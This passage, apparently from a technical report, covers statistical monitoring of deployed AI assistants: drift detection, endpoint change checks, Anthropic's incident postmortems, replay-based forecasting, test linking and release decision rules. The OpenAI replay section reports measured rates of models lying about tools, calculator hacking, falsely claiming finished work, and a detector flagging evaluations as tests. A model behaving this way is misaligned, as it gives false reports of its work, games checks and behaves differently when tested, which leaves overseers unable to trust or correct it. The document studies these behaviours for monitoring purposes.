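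Feng and colleagues tested the methods on 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020, using a model that predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. Diagnoses became less common over the period, so the original model increasingly overstated the risk. On an index of calibration error where 0 is ideal, the unchanged model averaged 1.53, BLR 0.69 and MarBLR 0.45. But when both methods could also draw on a continually retrained model, BLR scored 0.43 and MarBLR 0.48. The difference between BLR and MarBLR was negligible in most simulations, and the researchers concluded that the simpler BLR is good enough in most settings.

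That is somewhat reassuring for a company that doesn't want to fit a complicated model, but BLR's success doesn't show that old data are harmless. In its best result, BLR could draw on a retrained model, and both methods learned from a steady supply of correct outcomes. The guarantees cover only the average over the whole period, so either method can do worse than the original model for a while or for a particular group of patients.

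### Watching a provider's model

Graders may take weeks to notice a small change in the error rate. A company that rents its model can also watch directly for changes in the model, which requires no graders.

Some providers return the model's text along with the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the most likely next tokens. These log probabilities shift slightly whenever anyone changes the model's weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x", requests one token back and records the log probabilities. These vary a little even when the weights stay the same, partly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes, so the method compares averages over many requests.

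The researchers tested it on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models, with changes ranging from a single step of extra training to the removal of all the weights. They compared it with two other methods, one that compares accuracy on 100 algebra questions and one that compares the text of longer replies to 25 prompts. In the next table, the detection score is the probability that the method gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

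| Method | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Text of longer replies | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The costs are for one endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The lead over the algebra questions is too small to be sure of, but the difference in cost is very large.

At that price, Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one a year per endpoint. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because their weights are public.

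Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. The researchers used a threshold of 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual reading, which should exclude most chance fluctuations but also many small changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

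*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to detect changes in a model without log probabilities. This is useful because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. The method searches for short prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. A tiny change in the model is enough to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. This costs about $2.20 a year for a detection score of 0.9, compared with $67 for 0.88 with the best rival that also uses only text. In 23 days of daily checks, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, in which the company had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

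### A changed system may be no worse

These methods detect changes whether or not they are harmful. Together AI's replacement model was larger and may have been better for many customers. On another endpoint in the 2025 study, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. It adds up the evidence in a running score, much like an e-process. In tests, it detected a new model, a new version or a compressed copy at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in the setting that controls randomness. When it flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025,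 the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers. At DeepInfra, almost every check of one model in November 2025 raised an alarm, which is too often for a customer to keep ordering a full review after each one.

The error rate can also double while the provider's model stays the same, for instance because the company broke one of its own tools. So a change in the endpoint is best treated as a reason to grade extra conversations that week. If the error rate has risen, the change is a plausible cause.

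Between these cheap checks and human grading, the company can run fixed behavioural tests, which show both whether behaviour has changed and what has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) begins with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how large a difference chance alone produces. With 180 questions on each topic, the instrument could then reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. That is useful for common behaviour but too coarse for a rate that should stay below 2%.

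Kaplan then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, two clearly shifted but the overall score did not change, so an average can hide a decline in the one kind of behaviour that matters.

One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained on correct advice until more than three quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who shortened the reasoning to save money could therefore expose a problem that had not appeared in testing. Kaplan altered these small models on purpose, so the result doesn't show how common such hidden shifts are, but it is a good reason to count the reasoning setting as part of the system.

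### Anthropic's accounts of two episodes

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) are Anthropic's unusually detailed accounts of quality losses that its evaluations missed. Claude Code is the company's coding assistant.

| What changed | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August 2025 | Fix deployed 4 September, rolled out over the following weeks |
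| Wrong characters appeared in replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | Late August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

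The 2025 faults were in the infrastructure that serves the models, and the 2026 faults were in the software around them. In a blog post about the second account, Willison (2026) remarked that the models themselves were not to blame. None of the six faults was a deliberate change to a model's weights, and a check on the weights alone would have found nothing in either episode.

The routing error shows how hard a small fault is to detect. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. If such a fault hit the company's assistant, a weekly sample of 200 would contain one or two affected conversations. Even if every one of them became a serious error, the rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.8%, and a CUSUM set to detect 3% would typically take more than five weeks to signal. On 29 August, an unrelated change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem much worse,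 and at its peak, in one hour on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The harm was also uneven, because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later ones in the same exchange were likely to follow it. Some users were therefore affected repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may still record a success. The evaluations were also noisy. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

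In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating users' reports.

The 2026 problems got past it for other reasons. Anthropic's own tests had shown that lower reasoning effort gave slightly worse results in exchange for much faster replies, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The discarded reasoning came from a bug that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it when staff tried to reproduce it. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

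The length limit had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a single comparison will often fail to detect a real drop of 3 points.

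Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and have more of its staff use the same version as customers. It also said it would release changes that might make the product less capable gradually, after a waiting period. A gradual release is especially useful for detecting drift if the company chooses at random who gets the new version first. Both versions then serve the same mix of users in the same week, so a lasting difference in their error rates must come from the change.

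The earlier reforms did not prevent the later episode, though they were aimed mainly at a different part of the system. Neither account specifies how large a fault must be for the new evaluations to detect it, so outsiders can't tell whether these evaluations would catch the next fault sooner. In both episodes, users' complaints prompted the investigation. Complaints are a poor measure of the error rate, but a company can run a change detector on the number of complaints per thousand conversations and grade a random sample of conversations when it signals a change.

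## Carrying evidence over to a new version or context

After three weeks of live use, graders have found 21 serious errors in 600 of the assistant's conversations. Suppose the company now replaces the model behind the assistant. Because the company chose the date of the change, it doesn't need a detector to find it, but it must decide how much weight to give the 600 old grades.

Which old evidence remains useful depends on what changed. If the model is new and the customers are the same, the old grades lose much of their value, but the old questions are still good for testing. If the customers are new, the old grades still hold for each kind of question, but the mix of questions changes. A new tool can cause failures that couldn't have appeared in earlier conversations. If the company replaces its test, it can't compare old and new scores until it has a way to link them.

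### Discarding, pooling or discounting

The company could discard the old grades, pool them with the new ones as if nothing had happened, or count them at reduced weight. A *power prior*, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, covers all three options. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1:

prior for the new rate ∝ initial prior × (likelihood of the old data)ʷ

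The initial prior is what the company would have believed without the old data. Setting w to 0 discards the old data, and setting it to 1 pools them in full. If the initial prior is Beta(a, b) and the old record has x₀ errors in n₀ conversations, the power prior is

Beta(a + w x₀, b + w(n₀ − x₀))

For example, the company's Beta(2, 98) prior comes from the launch test's 8 errors in 400 conversations, with w = ¼ and an initial prior with zero weight.

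Suppose graders find 3 serious errors in the new version's first 200 conversations. The next table starts from a weak initial prior, Beta(1, 49), and adds the old version's 600 live conversations at three weights. The last column assumes 3 errors every week.

| Weight of the old record | Estimated error rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 2% | Estimate after ten such weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
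| None | 1.6% | 27% | 1.5% |
| One third | 2.4% | 71% | 1.7% |
| Full | 2.9% | 96% | 2.0% |

With full pooling, the company would raise the alarm about a version whose own observed rate is 1.5%. But discarding all the old data may be too generous to the new version, because an assistant still at the old rate of 3.5% would have a weekly rate this low about 8% of the time.

The right weight depends on how much error rates usually change between versions. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published live rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in two successive models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven of the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If the company with 600 old conversations thinks a change that large, in either direction, is about as likely as not, it should count them as only about 70. Ten times as many old conversations would count as only about 80, because more data on the old version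 can't reduce the uncertainty about what the update did. A fixed fraction such as one third therefore gives a long record too much weight.

The company can also let the new grades influence the weight. Suppose it gives a probability of one half each to "the old record applies in full" and "start afresh". Finding 3 errors in 200 is about 1.5 times as probable under the second option, so one week of grades raises that option's probability only to 59%. The overall probability of a breach is then 55%.

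As with any prior, the company should settle the weight, or the method for finding it, before grading the new version.

### When the mix of users changes

New users can push an unchanged assistant over its limit. Suppose an assistant makes serious errors in 1% of coding conversations and 5% of medical ones. With 80% of its traffic in coding and 20% in medicine, the overall rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

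Then a chain of clinics signs up, the split becomes 50/50, and the overall rate rises to 3.0%.

The company can forecast this by *reweighting* its old grades. Each old conversation gets a weight equal to its group's share of the new traffic divided by its group's share of the old sample. Suppose the old sample had 800 coding conversations with 8 errors and 200 medical ones with 10. The coding weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and the medical weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The forecast is

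(8 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000 = 3.0%

The forecast is less precise than the old estimate because half of it now rests on 200 conversations. The standard error rises from 0.42 to 0.79 percentage points, about what a fresh random sample of 470 conversations would give.

Reweighting assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same. That would be wrong if the old medical users mostly asked about fitness and the clinics' patients ask about drug doses. Splitting the medical group by topic would help, but only if the old sample has enough conversations on each topic.

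The method fails completely when the old data contain no cases of the new kind. Suppose 10% of the new traffic will be legal questions, which the assistant has never received, and the other 90% will have an error rate of 3.0%. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 2.7%, if the assistant never errs on legal questions, to 12.7%, if it always does. Reweighting cannot narrow this range because there are no old legal conversations to weight. Having only a handful helps little. If the old sample of 1,000 had included 5 legal conversations, each would get a weight of 20, and a single error among them would add 2 percentage points to the forecast.

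Even a small amount of new grading helps a lot here. If graders check 60 legal conversations and find no errors, the rule of three puts the legal error rate below about 5%, so legal questions add at most about half a percentage point to the overall rate. A little grading is also useful when the assistant gains a new tool. If it could previously only explain refunds and can now issue them, the company should concentrate its first week of grading on conversations in which it issues refunds.

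### Borrowing from a context that is probably no worse

Reweighting works only if there are failures to count. When the old record has none, conservative Bayesian inference can still carry over some of its evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has driven without failure in one city in autumn and winter and will now drive there, unchanged, in spring and summer.

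The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, where a scenario is a short episode of driving. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

- With 80% confidence, the winter failure rate is at most one in 10,000.
- With 80% confidence, the summer failure rate is at most one in 10,000.
- With 90% confidence, summer is no worse than winter.

The last belief connects the two seasons. In the example, it rests on a count of difficult scenarios, such as rain or glare in heavy traffic, which make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. Those shares make the belief plausible, but the assessor still has to choose the 90% figure. Regulators already use similar reasoning. The FDA has a standard of "substantial equivalence", and some transport rules require a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. In practice, assessors tend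 to reuse all of the old evidence or none of it, according to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues.

In the example, 200 clean summer scenarios with no winter record give a guaranteed confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, where it levels off. Clean winter scenarios are evidence against the car being dangerous in both seasons, but not against it being safe in winter and dangerous in summer. The 90% belief allows up to a 10% chance of the latter, which only summer driving can reduce.

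The paper equates 1,000 clean winter scenarios with about 120 clean summer ones, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. By the formula for a single context, 120 more summer scenarios would raise the confidence from 84.4% to only about 86%, and reaching 89.9% would take about 550 more. The paper is short and omits its proof, so it is better support for the general pattern, that evidence from another context counts partially and only up to a limit, than for any specific conversion rate.

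The method suits a company that moves its assistant to easier work. It wouldn't help with the clinics, because medical questions are harder for the assistant and nobody could justify being 90% sure that it would do no worse on them. It doesn't yet cover a new model either, since Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

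When the model changes, a developer can put the old questions to the new model. Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast misbehaviour in deployment. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each one, and had the new model reply. An LLM grader then checked the replies.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow OpenAI to learn from their data. Around 200,000 came from each of three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The other 700,000 were live conversations with GPT-5.4, which the researchers used to check the forecasts. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The forecasts for the earlier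 models were retrospective.

One comparison measured how well the replays and "Challenging Prompts" predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Challenging Prompts is an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change.

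Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The next table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Live rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
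| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replays predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which the old rate could not have revealed. For made-up facts, assuming no change would have been far more accurate than the replays. Over all 20 categories, the replays did no better on the registered score than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer than that assumption in 11 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Pooling old evidence in full is evidently hard to beat when two versions are similar. But developers most need to hear about the rates that change, and nobody knows in advance which ones will.

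Replayed conversations also look like real use to a model. The detector that flagged nearly all of the ordinary evaluations as tests flagged only 5.1% of the replays, almost the same rate as for live conversations.

The main weakness is that the replayed conversations come from users of the old model. If a new version is much better at tax questions, customers may bring it harder ones, which the replayed conversations won't contain. Williams and colleagues estimated the effect of such shifts by having GPT-5.4 respond to both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. They found that with a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring for two neighbouring versions, but they warn against assuming that the method would work after a large jump in capability.

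A replay also covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to that reply, although early experiments with several replies brought no clear improvement. Replays can also miss very rare behaviour. OpenAI estimates that the rarest behaviour it can measure this way occurs in about one in 200,000 messages.

Agents are a harder case, because their replies depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model tasked with telling real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood then, and records of past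 tool use, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The company could do the same on a small scale. Suppose it has 600 graded replies from the old version, 21 of them with serious errors. It has the new version answer the same 600 messages, and graders find serious errors in 13 replies. Both versions failed on 8 of those 13 messages, and only the new one failed on the other 5. The error rate is 1.3 percentage points lower, with a standard error of about 0.7 points because both versions answered the same messages. With two separate samples, the standard error would be nearly 1.0. The company must replay all 600 messages, though. If it replayed only the 21 that had gone wrong, it would find the 13 repairs but miss the 5 new failures. This may be another reason why Challenging Prompts, which consists of past failures, predicted changes poorly.

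### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public alternative, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had three GPT-5-series models answer 100,000 of them. Forecasts of live misbehaviour rates based on their answers were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time.

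Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Forecasts this imprecise can't be used to check a 2% limit, but they can separate failures that happen once in 1,000 replies from those that happen once in 100,000. The replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly its live rate, even though that behavior didn't exist when people wrote the prompts.

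The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat has few conversations that involve tools or longer tasks. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. As with the legal questions, an evaluator can't make up for missing cases by reweighting the ones they have.

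Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The match is striking for such different tests, but it doesn't establish that either ranking reflects live behaviour. To check that, other developers would have to compare such forecasts with their own private data, as OpenAI did.

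### Linking an old test to a new one

Suppose the company replaces its launch test with a harder one, also of 400 conversations. The old version made 8 serious errors on the old test (2%), and the new version makes 12 on the new test (3%). To check whether the assistant has got worse, the company runs the old version on the new test too. The old version makes 24 serious errors (6%), so the new version is better.

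To continue its old series of scores, the company has to convert the new score to the old scale. The old version failed three times as often on the new test as on the old one, so 3% on the new test corresponds to about 1% on the old. If we allow only for chance in the 12 errors, the 95% range is roughly 0.6% to 1.8%, which is below the limit. But the factor of three is also an estimate, based on 8 errors on the old test and 24 on the new one. Including that uncertainty widens the range to roughly 0.4% to 2.7%.

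An *anchor* is whatever two tests have in common. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that anchors can be shared questions or shared test-takers. Schools usually can't have every pupil sit every version of an exam, but the same model can take any number of tests as long as someone keeps it running.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had to extend its best-known test twice in 2026. The test measures a model's *time horizon*, the time skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes the first extension, from 170 tasks to 228. METR retested 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new set. The others were no longer available, needed different software, or were too far behind the best models to matter.

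METR was also changing the software that runs the tests, and the effect of that change could have been mistaken for an effect of the new tasks. So it ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, each with both the old and the new software. The software accounted for a fairly small part of the changes in results.

The new tasks made more difference. On the old set, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a 26-fold increase. On the new set, the horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. Comparing GPT-4's old score with GPT-5's new one would have given a 40-fold increase, which matches neither test. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the test now measured a slightly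 different quantity. METR hadn't rerun the oldest models, so it joined their old estimates to the new ones and labelled the result a hybrid.

The second extension came in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Results on very long tasks depend heavily on how METR estimates human times. In January's set, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by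 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. The growth rate would change if, for example, METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

The same proportional increase in human time does not always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A link between human time and difficulty fitted to short tasks may not hold for long ones.

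More anchors make it possible to check such assumptions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) looked at six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The line relating the two sets of scores had a slope of 1.31 in percentages and 0.98 in log-odds, so the conversion depends on the choice of scale. Detecting a 10% departure from the expected slope would take about 23 to 31 shared models. The paper recommends that anyone revising a test choose anchors deliberately, from different developers and over the full range of past scores. A company with one or two old versions can compare them with the new version on the same test, but it has no good way to check its conversion factor.

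Evaluators can carry the uncertainty in a link through to the final result. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) does this for tests whose questions change from one period to the next. It draws many plausible sets of question difficulties from the posterior and computes a separate link for each, using the questions that the periods share. The spread of the linked results then includes the uncertainty about the link. The company could do the same by repeating its conversion with many plausible factors in place of the single factor of three.

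A link between two tests works only if they measure roughly the same ability, and METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Nobody could have predicted this result by converting the same models' scores on coding tasks.

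## Setting decision rules for many metrics and repeated releases

After three weeks, the company puts the probability of a breach at 98%. It could now grade more conversations, restrict the assistant or withdraw it, and the right choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### From a probability to an action

Suppose a missed breach costs nine times as much as a needless intervention, and let p be the probability of a breach. If a needless intervention costs 1, intervening has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only when there is no breach. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 9p. These are equal when p is 0.1, so the company should intervene once the probability of a breach passes 10%.

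By the same arithmetic, the 95% alarm the company has used so far makes sense only if a needless intervention is 19 times as bad as a missed breach. Under the 10% rule, the company would have restricted the assistant from the first day, because the prior probability of a breach was already 41%. Two weeks with 4 errors in 400 live conversations would have lowered that probability to 7%, and the company could have lifted the restriction.

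This rule treats error rates of 2.1% and 6% as the same breach. That is right for a contract with a fixed penalty for exceeding 2%. If harm is proportional to the number of errors, the expected harm depends only on the posterior mean of the error rate, and the 2% threshold doesn't matter.

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week and is worth $50,000 a week before counting errors, and each serious error does $100 of harm. The company can restrict the assistant by passing the risky tenth of its conversations to staff, which costs $10,000 a week and prevents about half of the errors. The next table gives the net weekly value of each choice.

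| Posterior mean | Carry on | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40,000 | $35,000 | $0 |
| 3.3% (after week 3) | $17,000 | $23,500 | $0 |
| 10% | −$50,000 | −$10,000 | $0 |

With these prices, restricting is the best choice between 2% and 8%, and withdrawing is best above 8%. The prices are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate the cost of a serious error. But any threshold implies such an estimate, so it's better to argue about it openly before the data arrive.

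Grading more conversations is inexpensive, but it doesn't protect customers in the meantime. Waiting for more grades is worthwhile only if some plausible result would change the decision. After week 3, even a fourth week with no errors would leave the probability of a breach at 86%, so a company with a 10% threshold has no reason to wait before restricting the assistant.

When the company restricts the assistant's use and has staff handle the risky conversations, it also stops learning how well the assistant would have handled them. One solution is to have the assistant keep drafting answers for staff to check, so that graders can still grade the drafts.

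### Twenty metrics at once

The company will probably watch more than one error rate. It might also count rude replies, leaks of personal data and wrong refunds. If it has twenty independent metrics, all within their limits, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The chance is lower if the metrics tend to rise and fall together.

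The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each metric 0.25% and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however the metrics are related. A stricter threshold also misses more real problems. In a single test after 600 conversations, the alarm for a 2% limit would need 24 errors instead of 19, and the chance of detecting a true rate of 4% would fall from 88% to 53%. Restoring the 88% chance would take about 1,100 conversations. The company can also divide the 5% unequally and give the largest share to the failures that matter most.

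Another option is to combine e-process scores. The average of twenty scores is a valid score against the claim that all twenty metrics are within their limits, even if the metrics are related. But averaging dilutes a single bad result. If nineteen scores are near zero, the twentieth must reach 400 to bring the average to 20. Multiplying the scores is far more powerful when many metrics are slightly worse, since twenty scores of 3 average only 3 but multiply to about 3.5 billion. However, multiplication requires independent metrics, and metrics graded from the same conversations are rarely independent. Neither combined score identifies which metric is at fault.

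Hierarchical models change the estimates instead of the threshold by pulling extreme results towards the average. This works well for one error rate measured across twenty customer groups. It is harder to justify for twenty different metrics, because the rate of rude replies is a poor guide to the rate of data leaks. These models also don't guarantee any particular false alarm rate.

A company that acts on expected costs can argue that it needs no correction for the number of metrics. If it has estimated the cost of a needless intervention accurately and its prior reflects how rarely each metric goes wrong, the 10% rule is right for each metric, however many there are. More metrics will produce more needless interventions, but the company has already accounted for their cost. The argument also assumes that the interventions are separate. It fails if each alarm triggers the same expensive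 response, such as withdrawing the assistant, or if staff start to ignore alarms because most are false.

### Ten candidates and an inflated winner

Repeated releases raise the same problem. Suppose developers test ten revised versions of the assistant, none better than the current one, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developers compare all ten with a single test of the current version, the chance is about 25%. False improvements then tend to occur together, because if the current version happens to score low in that test, every revised version looks better by comparison.

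Choosing the candidate with the best score also makes its performance look better than it is. Suppose all ten candidates have a true error rate of 2% and graders check 400 conversations with each. The candidates will average 8 errors each, but the best of the ten will average only about 4, an apparent rate of 1%. Each test is unbiased, but choosing the lowest error rate selects for luck as well as quality. If graders check another 400 conversations with the winner, they should expect 8 errors.

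A hierarchical model can correct the winner's score by comparing the spread of the ten results with the spread expected from chance alone. Each result has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If the candidates' true rates also vary by about 0.7 points around 2%, roughly half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, and the model would estimate its rate at 1.5%. If the true rates hardly vary, the estimate should be close to 2%. Ten results give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a fresh test of the winner is safer.

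### Revising against the same test

The inflation gets worse when developers keep using the same test. Suppose they test five rounds of ten candidates, and each revision changes which of the 400 test conversations fail but leaves the true failure rate at 2%. After all five rounds, the best score will average about 2.5 errors, or 0.6%. Real developers can be misled faster because they read the failures. They can fix the eight failed conversations one by one until the test shows no errors, while similar conversations outside the test still fail.

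The usual protection is a second test that developers don't see and that the company uses only for the final candidate. Each time developers revise the system because of its result, the second test becomes a little more like the first, so the company must eventually replace it. Weekly samples of live conversations don't have this problem because each sample is new.

Some AI systems now revise themselves, which makes these rounds much quicker. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, a method for deciding whether to keep a revision. In each round, a program proposes several edited copies of itself, and BranchCert compares them with the current version on a fixed set of tasks. It then accepts a named candidate, concludes that none is good enough, or reports that the budget ran out before it could decide. In the main experiment, a candidate had to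 gain at least 2 percentage points on mathematics problems and lose no more than 2 on general knowledge questions.

BranchCert runs the candidates through the tasks in one shared random order, so it needs the current version's result on each task only once. It uses confidence sequences to stop as soon as the verdict is clear. A variant also uses results from earlier rounds to predict how each candidate will compare with the current version on each task. It fixes these predictions before drawing the random order, so inaccurate predictions make it slower but not less reliable.

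BranchCert limits the chance of ever giving a wrong verdict to 5%, however many rounds it runs. It does this by giving each round a smaller share of the 5% than the one before. The first round gets about 3 percentage points, the second about 0.8 and the eighth about 0.05. The company could divide its own allowance among successive releases in the same way.

Wang and colleagues had the model Qwen3.5-9B rewrite its own system prompt in six series of eight rounds. Each round had eight candidates and 3,000 tasks, so testing everything would have taken 27,000 runs. The version with predictions needed 19.4% of these runs on average, and the version without them needed 23.2%. In replays with different task orders, both versions always reached the same verdict as the full results. In 41 of the 48 rounds, no candidate was good enough.

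They also replayed the rounds with a common shortcut, which accepts the first candidate that beats the current version on three tasks without doing worse on a few control tasks. It accepted a candidate that failed the requirements in 57.8% of replays with three tasks and 78.6% with ten. Some of those candidates may have been real improvements of less than 2 points. But when they used the shortcut to control the process itself, 18 of the 22 revisions it accepted failed the requirements, and the final prompts did slightly worse at mathematics than the original ones.

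With the same budget, BranchCert completed 12 rounds and raised mathematics accuracy by 11.2 points, while testing every candidate in full allowed only 4 rounds and raised accuracy by 5.3 points. The comparison used only three starting points, and the difference barely exceeds its margin of error.

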